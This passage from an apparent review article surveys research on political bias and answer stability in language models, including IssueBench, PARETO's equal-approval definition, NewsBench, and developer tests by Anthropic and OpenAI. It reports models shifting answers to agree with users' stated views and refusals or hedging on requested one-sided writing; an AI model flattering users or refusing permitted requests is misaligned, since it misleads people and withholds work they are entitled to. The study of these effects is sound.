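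A tendency to say "yes" could explain part of the gap across related questions. In the English questions about the United States, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions and 65% of the controversial ones. A model that always said "yes" would therefore appear more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. A gap also appeared across paraphrases, where this tendency shouldn't affect the comparison because "yes" normally keeps its meaning.

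Moore and colleagues also gave controversial questions to 165 people and found that large models were about as consistent as the people, or more consistent. The comparison favors the models because a model that moves from 55% "yes" to 45% "yes" scores close to zero for inconsistency, while a person who is equally unsure has to pick one answer each time and may appear to reverse completely.

The other study suggests that having a correct answer doesn't guarantee stability. Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, gave a GPT-3.5 model 1,268 statements, sorted into facts, misconceptions, controversies, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fiction. They asked "Is this true?" and then tried three other wordings, forcing a yes or no at temperature zero. The table shows how often the answer changed from the one given to "Is this true?":

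| Type of statement | "…true in the real world?" | "As a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge…" | "I think… Do you think I am right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5.0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Controversies | 5.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Misconceptions | 13.3% | 18.3% | 15.8% |

Misconceptions are claims that many people believe but experts know to be false, such as the claim that astronauts float because they are too far away for gravity to matter. Questions about misconceptions have correct answers, but with all three wordings the model changed its answer to them more often than to questions about controversies. Conflicting text on the internet may make a question hard for a model whether or not it has a correct answer.

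Few of these controversies may be political, since the category also covers disputes about health, such as whether long exposure to sunlight is good for people. Some answers also changed because the model misinterpreted the prompt. For the statement that universal healthcare should be available to all, the "real world" wording led the model to reply that, unfortunately, it isn't currently available to all. A scorer would record this as "no", although "unfortunately" suggests agreement with the statement.

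### Framing without politics

Model answers on professional tasks can be extremely sensitive to framing. *FramingQA* covers questions in law, medicine and finance, along with instructions for simulated robots. The open-weight models it tested had moderate average accuracy but, in some cases, almost no consistency. They answered a question correctly in one version and incorrectly when the framing, or just the phrasing of the same framing, changed. The researchers always took the model's most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the inconsistency.

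Strict consistency scores fall quickly as the number of versions grows. If a model has an independent 70% chance of being right on each of ten versions, it will get all ten right only about 3% of the time. Near-zero consistency on legal questions is therefore not directly comparable with, say, a 17% reversal rate between two wordings of a political question. Even so, results like these suggest that fragility is not peculiar to politics, as does Seo and colleagues' experiment with wrong suggestions on factual questions.

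Models have also shown the gain-loss effect. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three chatbots chose between two treatment programmes, and all three changed their choice when the prompt described deaths instead of lives saved. An updated version of Google's Bard gave consistent answers in August 2023. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single famous problem, especially since models may have seen that problem in training.

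WildFrame, a test by Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, avoids that problem by using naturally occurring texts. Its main finding, as Adas and colleagues summarise it, is that framing affects models much as it affects people. Models may therefore get some of their sensitivity to framing from ordinary human associations with words, which they would pick up from text on any subject.

### Why political answers might change more

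When a question has a correct answer, a model can be more confident in its answer, which makes rewording less likely to change it. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of "yes", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1. A model that starts at 50% falls to 27%, while one that starts at 99% falls only to 97%. The log-odds shift equally in both cases, but only the first model appears sensitive to wording. If political questions tend to start near 50% and factual ones near 99%, political answers will change more often even if rewording shifts the log-odds equally for both.

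Khatun and Brown's results fit this explanation, because low-confidence answers were most common for misconceptions, fiction and controversies, and less common for facts. Researchers could test the explanation by pairing political questions with neutral ones on which the model is equally unsure. They could also compare changes in log-odds, although these become unreliable when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

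Training models to stay neutral may add to the difference. A chatbot that has learned to avoid taking sides may have no strong preference when a prompt forces it to choose, so a slight change of wording could decide the answer. Moore and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Across related questions, Llama 3's average inconsistency was 0.12 before this training and 0.19 after it. Scores for individual topics ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 before training and from 0 to 0.45 after it. The trained model was perfectly consistent on women's rights but highly inconsistent on euthanasia.

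Both topics are political, so the training did not make all political answers less consistent. The untrained model may also have looked consistent only because it did not strongly favor any answer. By this kind of measure, a model that gives "yes" a 60% probability on every question has no inconsistency, provided "yes" always means the same thing, while a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option can show a complete reversal. Moore and colleagues couldn't trace the cause because the developers had not released the training data.

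Refusals can distort the comparison in either direction. A model that refuses to discuss a candidate with both Democrats and Republicans will look very stable, but if it refuses only one group, its answers will differ greatly. In the election data, Cen and colleagues asked which candidate best fitted each of 27 descriptions, such as "most trustworthy", and non-answers made up more than 40% of the scores for every description. GPT-4 had one of the highest rates of non-answers and was also among the models least affected by the user's identity, though the researchers did not test whether the two were connected.

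In the experiment by Adas and colleagues, refusals appear to have hidden an effect. When the prompt stated a belief about abortion without an instruction, models agreed with the user in 50.8% of answers, disagreed in 39.6% and avoided a yes or no in 9.6%. The researchers compared the 50.8% with a baseline of 50% and found no significant effect, but that baseline is appropriate only if every answer takes a side. Among the answers that took a side, 56.2% agreed with the user, almost exactly the rate for freedom of speech.

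## Everyday requests graded for balance by models and by people

Most of the experiments so far asked models for a verdict, such as agree or disagree. People also ask chatbots for speeches, blog posts and explanations, which can favour one side without stating a verdict. Several research teams and two developers have built tests from such requests and graded whole answers. The tests use different criteria for a good answer, which affects the grades.

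### Writing requests taken from real conversations

To build realistic writing requests for *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They used filters and a GPT-4 classifier to reduce these to about 32,100 English messages on political subjects. They then used software to group similar messages and drew 212 issues from the groups, including "AI regulation" and "capitalism".

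The templates came from the same messages. Annotators took the writing requests, replaced the issue with a blank and deleted anything that favoured a side, which produced 3,916 different templates. They kept the spelling mistakes, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". Each of the 212 issues has three framings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every framing with every template gives 2,490,576 prompts.

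In November 2024 the researchers ran a smaller set of prompts, using 1,000 of the templates, on eight models and collected five answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave every answer one of six labels. "Mostly for" and "mostly against" meant the answer took one side but mentioned the other. On 500 answers that people had labelled, Llama often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never confused "for" with "against".

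The table shows the label that at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts shared, counted over the 212 issues:

| Framing | Only for | Mostly for | Neutral | Mostly against | Only against | Refusal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 15 |

With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini's responses had a majority label on 180 of the 212 issues. That label was "neutral" on 69 of them, so the model took a side by default on 111 issues, slightly over half of the total. Nearly everyone would want it to take a side on some of these, since 25 of the 212 issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

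The wording of an issue's name may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's default stance on it. The model was most neutral on "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", and most favourable towards "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability". An essay on the ethics of something naturally covers several views, but few people would write an essay against helping the homeless. Running the same templates with "homelessness policy" instead of "helping the homeless" would show how much the name matters.

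### Following a framing and resisting it

In POLI-SHIFT, loaded terms only implied a side. The phrase "capitalism being good" is closer to an instruction, so a model that praises capitalism in response is doing what the user asked. GPT-4o-mini followed the positive framing on 167 issues and the negative framing on 197.

These counts probably understate how often the model complied. If 45% of the texts on an issue were "only for" and another 45% "mostly for", 90% would have followed the instruction, but the issue would not be counted because neither label had a majority. At least half of the texts shared a label that didn't fit the instruction (neutral, the opposite side or refusal) on 12 issues with positive framing and on none with negative framing. For the issues with no majority label, the counts don't show how many texts complied. The gap between 167 and 197 may also come from the issues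 themselves rather than from bias in the model, because some of the 212 issues, such as domestic violence, are harder to praise than any of them is to criticise.

Models hedged more often than they failed to take the requested side. On 77 issues with positive framing and 86 with negative framing, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the requested side but included something from the other side. Röttger and colleagues consider this a mild distortion because the user hadn't asked for the other side.

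Models also hedged unevenly. The more often a neutral request produced unqualified praise of an issue, the less often a negative request produced unqualified criticism of it (a correlation of −0.65). A user who wants an essay against gender-inclusive language can therefore get one, but it is likely to contain more caveats than an essay in favour. The crimes and hateful ideologies probably strengthen the correlation, because models never praise them by default and readily condemn them on request. Recalculating it on contested issues alone would better estimate the resistance that ordinary users meet.

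### A Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They translated 77 of the templates and combined each with 107 policy proposals, most of them from voting-advice websites. With three framings and six models, this came to 148,302 requests in Swedish, which they sent between 30 July and 12 August. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers.

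Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the six models refused only 0.9% of the time. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar default stances, while GPT wrote neutral texts more often and Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. When the prompt called a proposal a good or bad idea, the models largely took the same position.

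Grok's answers on one proposal show how much the kind of text requested can matter. Bruinsma and colleagues gave it 77 neutral requests about whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, changing only the template. Twelve answers were in favour, 25 were neutral, 37 were against and three were refusals. The average on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for) was −0.46, which looks like mild opposition, but 11 texts argued only in favour and 20 argued only against. The researchers haven't yet analysed which kinds of text produce which stance. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the spread may be noise, even at temperature zero.

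Some of the requests classed as neutral may not have been neutral. The paper's English example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already takes a side. If the Swedish prompts had the same form, some of the default stances would reflect compliance with the request. The labels are also provisional, because two people were still due to check a sample of 540 answers when the paper appeared.

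Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Part of the pattern could also come from the scoring, because parties could score −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, but never 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be 1 point from a party that mildly agreed or disagreed and 2 points from one that fully agreed or disagreed. It would therefore look closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics.

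### Anthropic's paired requests

Developers publish tests of their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair sets the same task from opposite sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The model also recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged opposing views.

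In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Developers have since replaced most of these models. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to earlier models on bias and integrity.

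The comparison between companies is rough because Claude, Grok and Llama answered with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores, so the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be due to the set-up as much as to the models. The test also covers mainly American politics and only the first answer in a conversation.

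A model with a high score can still have a default stance. It could write equally good essays for and against gun control on request, but still favour gun control whenever a user asked for an essay about it without specifying a side. IssueBench would detect this because it includes neutral requests. Equal strength of evidence is also an odd target when one side has better evidence, since a model could reach it by weakening the stronger case.

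### OpenAI's charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions instead of a pair, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The neutral question about the southern US border is about its role in security, humanitarian matters and the economy. The strongly conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the strongly liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

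GPT-5 with reasoning graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view for political reasons
- amplifying the slant of the question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing without a good reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on strongly charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones. When models showed bias, they mostly gave opinions of their own, covered only one side or amplified the user's language, and they rarely refused to answer. The worst overall scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

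The five questions on a topic differ in content as well as wording. On family values, for instance, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the strongly conservative one is why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A model might do worse on the second because of its tone or because it is a harder question. Charged questions get worse answers in this test, but the test can't isolate the effect of charged wording.

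OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. This is weak evidence about political conversations, because the total includes responses to nonpolitical requests, such as those for recipes or code. If 1% of responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased. If only 0.1% were about politics, the same overall rate would mean that 10% of them were biased.

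### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, recruited 7,434 Americans to grade answers, which neither developer had asked the public to do, and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and used one survey question per issue to sort participants into two sides.

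The researchers took the prompts from Reddit, lightly editing ten posts for each issue, two at each of five points from strongly for to strongly against. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered all 200 prompts in about 150 words, with no instruction about which stance to take. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length. Each prompt therefore had eight answers, for a total of 1,600.

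Every participant read four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale on which "disagree" is 0.25, "neither" is 0.5 and "agree" is 0.75.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval of answer $y$ on the two sides. The first step is to discard every answer that another one beats, meaning that the other gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other side. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

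$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}}\;|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|$$

The average ratings over all 20 issues show why both steps are necessary:

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
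| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers have as small a gap as the balanced answers. But both sides preferred the balanced answers, so Grok's are not on the frontier. A test that measured only slant would have rated the two equally.

When Stray and colleagues applied the definition issue by issue, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer won on more than three. Default answers from every model except Grok got more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. This fits an earlier study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But on school vouchers and the protection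 of hate speech, most of the default answers in the Stray study did better with the conservative side.

### What balance costs

The table suggests that balanced answers only modestly lower approval among users who want agreement, which matters to companies worried about losing them. Conservatives rated the conservative case 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, and liberals rated the liberal case 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69, a drop of 0.06, or about 8%, for each group. Both groups rated the balanced answer 0.21 higher than an answer that took the opposing side. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, the drop was at most 2%.

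Balanced answers did worse on some topics than they did on average. The balanced answer on abortion lowered conservatives' approval by 26%, and the one on moving police funding to social services lowered liberals' approval by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to the answers including the other side at all. One participant wrote about a balanced answer on school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin".

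Balanced answers might also be at a greater disadvantage in real use. Participants saw one answer at a time, whereas a person choosing between chatbots could compare a balanced answer directly with one that agreed with them. The score of 0.68 is lukewarm, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". The study provides good evidence that both sides can accept the same answer, but weaker evidence that either side would be enthusiastic about it.

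### Lower approval after charged prompts

Participants approved less of answers to charged prompts than of answers to neutral ones, especially when the models had answered by default. The drop was statistically significant for both somewhat charged and very charged prompts (p < 0.01), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop, and with 208,152 ratings even a small one could be statistically significant.

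The cause is uncertain too. Participants saw the prompt above the answer, so a hostile question may have made them view any answer less favourably. The answers also differed, because an angry question about deportation prompts a different reply than a survey question does. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same answer under neutral and charged versions of the question. If approval was still lower under the charged version, the difference would be due to the question.

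OpenAI found an effect in the same direction, using different questions and a model as the grader. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that charged prompts lead to worse answers, but neither test shows precisely how much worse.

### Objections to equal approval

People can approve of answers that are false. Stray and colleagues limited the study to policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing. They also hypothesize that each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push approved answers towards the truth. This seems optimistic for errors that neither side would notice. The participants were not fact-checkers, and the answers they read were too short to include much evidence.

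Repeating bad ideas may also spread them. Stray and colleagues reply that a view with enough supporters to create a controversy is no longer fringe, and that excluding its supporters could turn them against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence.

Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage. The researchers reply that equal approval gives a minority as much say as a majority, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They concede that unequal weights might sometimes be right.

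Someone must also decide which sides to represent. PARETO assumes two sides, which suits American survey questions better than Swedish party politics. The researchers suggest a more general rule: group people by their opinions and represent any group that is sufficiently like-minded and large enough. With room for three positions and a population of 900, a group of 300 would be large enough.

A harder problem is that people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The stronger the case an answer makes for one side, the less the other side may approve. Stray and colleagues hope that each side will also give a lower rating to an answer that makes its own case weakly, so that both cases stay strong. But the rule could equally favour a bland answer that offends nobody. There is a hint of this in the answers that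 participants liked. They praised 82% of the default ones for being clear and concise, but only 72% of the balanced ones.

### A different standard for each kind of question

Equal approval also suits some requests better than others. A student who asks for the affirmative speech in a debate doesn't want a paragraph arguing the other side. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) therefore treat neutrality as a property of the question and the answer together. The team, which works with Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. They turned the experts' reasoning into a flowchart for identifying the kind of question and then applying the rules for that kind.

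A companion paper, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describes some of the rules. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of question | Example | A neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Write a speech in favour of letting immigrants without legal status apply for citizenship. | Makes the case as requested. Refusing is a failure. |
| Loaded | Why do politicians let illegals take our jobs? | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting. |
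| Normative | Should these immigrants be able to apply for citizenship? | Presents the positions in a balanced way without steering the user. |
| Open-ended | How has immigration without legal status changed the country? | Appeals to complexity only where the matter is complex, never as cover for one side. |

Another category is purely factual questions, where the published rule against treating weakly supported and well-supported claims as equals matters most. An answer would fail if it gave equal space to two estimates of a wage effect, one from a large body of research and one from a campaign leaflet.

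These standards differ on hedging, so a model can improve on one test by getting worse on another. Suppose a user asks for an essay against carbon taxes and gets one with a paragraph of caveats. Röttger and colleagues would call the caveats a mild distortion. In Anthropic's test, the caveats would raise the model's score for acknowledging opposing views, and if the matching essay in favour of carbon taxes had similar caveats, the pair would still count as even-handed. Under the experts' rule for directed questions, the essay is acceptable only if it still carries out the request faithfully.

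Two experts independently labelled whether answers were neutral, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72). Forum AI then adjusted a model judge until it reproduced expert labels. On 159 new answers, the judge matched the expert labels 86% of the time.

With that judge, Wilde and colleagues tested four models on 3,135 questions in May 2026:

| Model | Neutral answers | Direction of failures with a clear lean |
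|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | Left 4.9 times as often as right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | Left 12.7 times as often as right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | Left 15.5 times as often as right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | Right 4.2 times as often as left |

Claude and Gemini failed almost equally often, and Claude's ratio is higher only because its failures were more one-sided. The 0.8-point gap between their pass rates is far smaller than the judge's 14% error rate. The 13-point gap between Gemini and Grok is harder to dismiss as judge error.

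Wilde and colleagues criticise developers for deriving their criteria from model outputs, and cite OpenAI's test as an example. OpenAI did choose the five faults in its test after studying how its models' answers went wrong, so the test could omit faults that people would object to but that seldom appeared in those answers. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that Forum AI's approach also has limits: expert consensus is not truth, another panel might draw the lines elsewhere, and a single verdict hides cases on which experts reasonably differ. The full flowchart is proprietary and the questions are secret, to stop developers from training models to pass, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

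### How far to trust model judges

PARETO's scores come directly from people, while the final scores in the other tests depend on a model judge. Anthropic checked its judge by having other models grade some of the same pairs. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%.

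These agreement rates are high partly because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, which is about the average score of the six models, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. Agreement of 92% would then give a Cohen's kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which is moderate. Models that agree may also share the same mistakes.

The graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders had the same written instructions but seem to have judged even-handedness differently. Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar gap between judges using a rubric based on Anthropic's.

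Expert guidance appears to improve model judges. Goldfarb and colleagues had two AI coding agents design their own judges of source quality from a short description of the task, without expert labels. The better of the two agreed only weakly with experts on which sources were bad (kappa 0.30), while the judge built on expert rules agreed much more closely (0.79). But rating sources differs from rating neutrality, and the gap may be smaller when a developer writes a careful rubric, since the unguided judges had invented their own scales.

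Loaded terms in the answers may have swayed POLI-SHIFT's judges, and a slanted request could sway a judge too. In the Swedish study, the classifier read the original request along with the answer. A request that called the euro a bad idea might have led the classifier to label a mixed essay as opposing it, making the models look more compliant than they were. Messing found that the wording of the scoring prompt hardly mattered, but this is limited reassurance because the finding comes from a safety benchmark unrelated to political slant.

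The grading instructions can be slanted too. In simplified form, OpenAI's instructions tell the judge to act as "a grader that penalizes political bias" and to list every relevant problem, and a judge told to look for faults will probably find some. That might be one reason even OpenAI's own reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, don't score zero. Researchers could measure both effects by grading the same finished answers several times, reversing or removing the slant of the user's question and replacing the instructions to penalise bias with instructions to credit fairness. Any change in the grade would come from the judge, because the answer would be identical.

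Human raters need a similar check. In PARETO, the statement "This AI response is biased against my view" correlated most weakly with the other six, even after the researchers reversed its scale. They attribute this to the extra effort of answering a statement worded in the opposite direction from the rest.

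## Tests of structured prompts

When a model's answer depends on the choice of verb or the order of the options, one remedy is to organise the prompt better. Researchers have tried adding worked examples, arguments, definitions or required steps to the prompt. Most then checked whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded, and a few checked whether answers to related questions are consistent. Hardly anyone has measured whether structure makes the parts of a single political answer agree with each other.

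### Sixty answered questions before the target question

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used the answers that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had given to a voting-advice questionnaire as candidates in 2023. Each prompt contained 60 yes-or-no questions with one politician's answers, laid out as if the model had given them. Each prompt ended with one of seven questions about values, such as whether "someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures". The researchers defined the model's bias as its average probability of "yes" across all the politicians minus the share of politicians who had said yes.

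To measure stability, they had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each target question and calculated the standard deviation of the bias across them:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(b_k-\bar b\right)^2}$$

Here $b_k$ is the bias with paraphrase $k$, $\bar b$ is the average bias, and $K$ is 50. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out $\bar b$, but the published figures only make sense with it. One model's bias averaged about 50 points in size while its $s$ averaged 1.9, which the printed formula could not produce.)

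Suppose 55% of the politicians agree with a statement. Under four paraphrases of the bare question, a model gives "yes" probabilities of 90%, 20%, 80% and 30%. The biases are +35, −35, +25 and −25 points, so $s$ is about 30. When the 60 answered questions are placed before the question, the probabilities become 60%, 70%, 65% and 65%. The biases are now +5, +15, +10 and +10 points, and $s$ falls to about 3.5. The answers vary much less across paraphrases, but the average bias has risen from zero to 10 points, so a lower $s$ doesn't mean the model is less biased.

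These are the results for the chat versions of the models, averaged over the seven questions:

| Model | $s$ with no examples | $s$ with random answers | $s$ with a politician's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Every model's answers became more stable. But in three of the five models, random answers improved stability about as much as real ones, so most of the gain probably came from seeing the answer format. Only the two larger Llama models made noticeable use of the politicians' views. Stability can mean little, though. Before chat training, OLMo answered "no" in all 1,222 predictions and had the lowest $s$ of any model.

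The gains also varied by question. For Llama 405B, $s$ fell from 39.4 to 1.3 on redistributing wealth, but only from 46.9 to 38.4 on whether digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks. $s$ rose from 1.0 to 4.6 on whether punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them.

The method provides some evidence of coherence across related questions. Llama 405B predicted the politicians' real answers 88.8% of the time, whereas always choosing the more common answer would have been right 61.6% of the time. The model was therefore fitting its answer to the politician's other 60 answers, but this meant matching a politician's views, much as a persona prompt asks a model to do. Haller and colleagues accept that a model with little bias on this test may still lean one way when given no context.

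### Five ways of asking nine models

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, first with direct questions. Later prompts added an argument against the model's stance, gave one argument for each side, reversed the question, or translated it into the languages of the countries involved. Each technique had three wordings, and the majority answer counted as the model's stance.

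In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, no technique changed the stance. On two issues, no technique changed any model's stance. All nine models answered that the 2017 blockade of Qatar by four Arab countries was unjustified and that Palestinians are oppressed. The techniques changed Grok-3-mini's stance on 5 issues and Mistral 7B's on 19.

| Technique | Stances changed | Combinations tested |
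|---|---|---|
| Opposing argument | 45 | 216 |
| Argument for each side | 37 | 216 |
| Reversed question | 27 | 216 |
| Translation | 30 | 126 |

Translation may have ranked first partly because, when the countries in a dispute had different languages, the researchers counted a change if either language produced one.

Stances changed almost as often under ordinary rewording as under the techniques. In the published results for the direct questions, 42 of the 216 combinations include at least one wording that produced the opposite stance. The researchers ran each wording only once, at a high temperature, so they could not separate the effect of wording from random variation. A majority of three answers varies less than a single answer, so the 42 and the 45 are only roughly comparable. The small differences between techniques may also be due to chance.

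The study shows that adding an argument for each side can change a model's stance, but not whether answers to the three wordings agreed more often with both arguments present. Adding both arguments also didn't keep models neutral. The only model that took no side on Kashmir when asked directly, o3-mini, took a side under all four other techniques.

Reversing a question tests whether a model answers related questions coherently. The models kept their stance in 189 of 216 cases, and some of the other 27 may not be real inconsistencies. One reversed pair is whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can coherently say yes to both.

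The 118 stances that never changed are only weak evidence that the models' positions are firm. The arguments were just a clause long (for example, that Greek control of the Aegean islands "creates instability"), so they were unlikely to change a model's answer. Testing more techniques could have lowered that number but not raised it.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested the simplest addition to a prompt, a request for neutrality, in their study of the left-wing slant that users perceive in popular models. In the study, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), telling models to take a neutral stance made their answers more ambivalent, users saw the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly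 more interested in using the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that perceived left-wing slant fell most among Republicans.

The 180,126 ratings are good evidence that a short instruction can change how people perceive an answer. They are much weaker evidence about coherence. An ambivalent answer would probably do well on a test of rewording because it has no clear stance to reverse, but the model might still reverse itself when a user asks for a yes or no. Ambivalent answers also aren't necessarily balanced, since they can avoid making a case for either side. The balanced answers that both sides rated well in PARETO made a case for each.

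### A label learned in training

An instruction may work better if training has taught the model what the instruction refers to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on slanted writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts from four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When writing from a progressive perspective, Claude answered progressive requests well and conservative ones badly, and it did the reverse from a conservative perspective.

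One version of the model trained on these texts without labels. A second saw a label in each prompt that correctly described the perspective, and a third saw labels assigned at random. For the test, Harris and colleagues used a label that no version had met in training. It read "UNBIASED", followed by a sentence about treating all political perspectives with equal rigour. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded answers to Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of opposing requests:

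| Version of Llama | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Slanted texts, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted texts, random labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted texts, correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on slanted texts | 82.0% |

The word "UNBIASED" did not improve the version with random labels, so its wording can't explain the 15-point improvement. The version with correct labels had apparently learned that the label predicts the slant, and applied this to a label it hadn't seen.

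The last row shows that the original model, given the same label, was more even-handed than any of the retrained ones, although it also refused more often. The labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through the slanted training. They may help a developer who can't remove the slant from the training data, but the experiment doesn't show that they would improve a model whose training was reasonably balanced.

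Harris and colleagues treat the results as showing only the direction of an effect, because the grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts and may have scored its style too highly. Any such bias probably matters less when comparing the three retrained versions with each other, since all three were trained on the same texts.

### Codebooks as prompts

Questions about values have no agreed right answers, so researchers can't show that a steadier stance is a better one. They can check a model's answers when the task is to classify texts that people have already labelled. The usual score for each category is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the true cases it finds):

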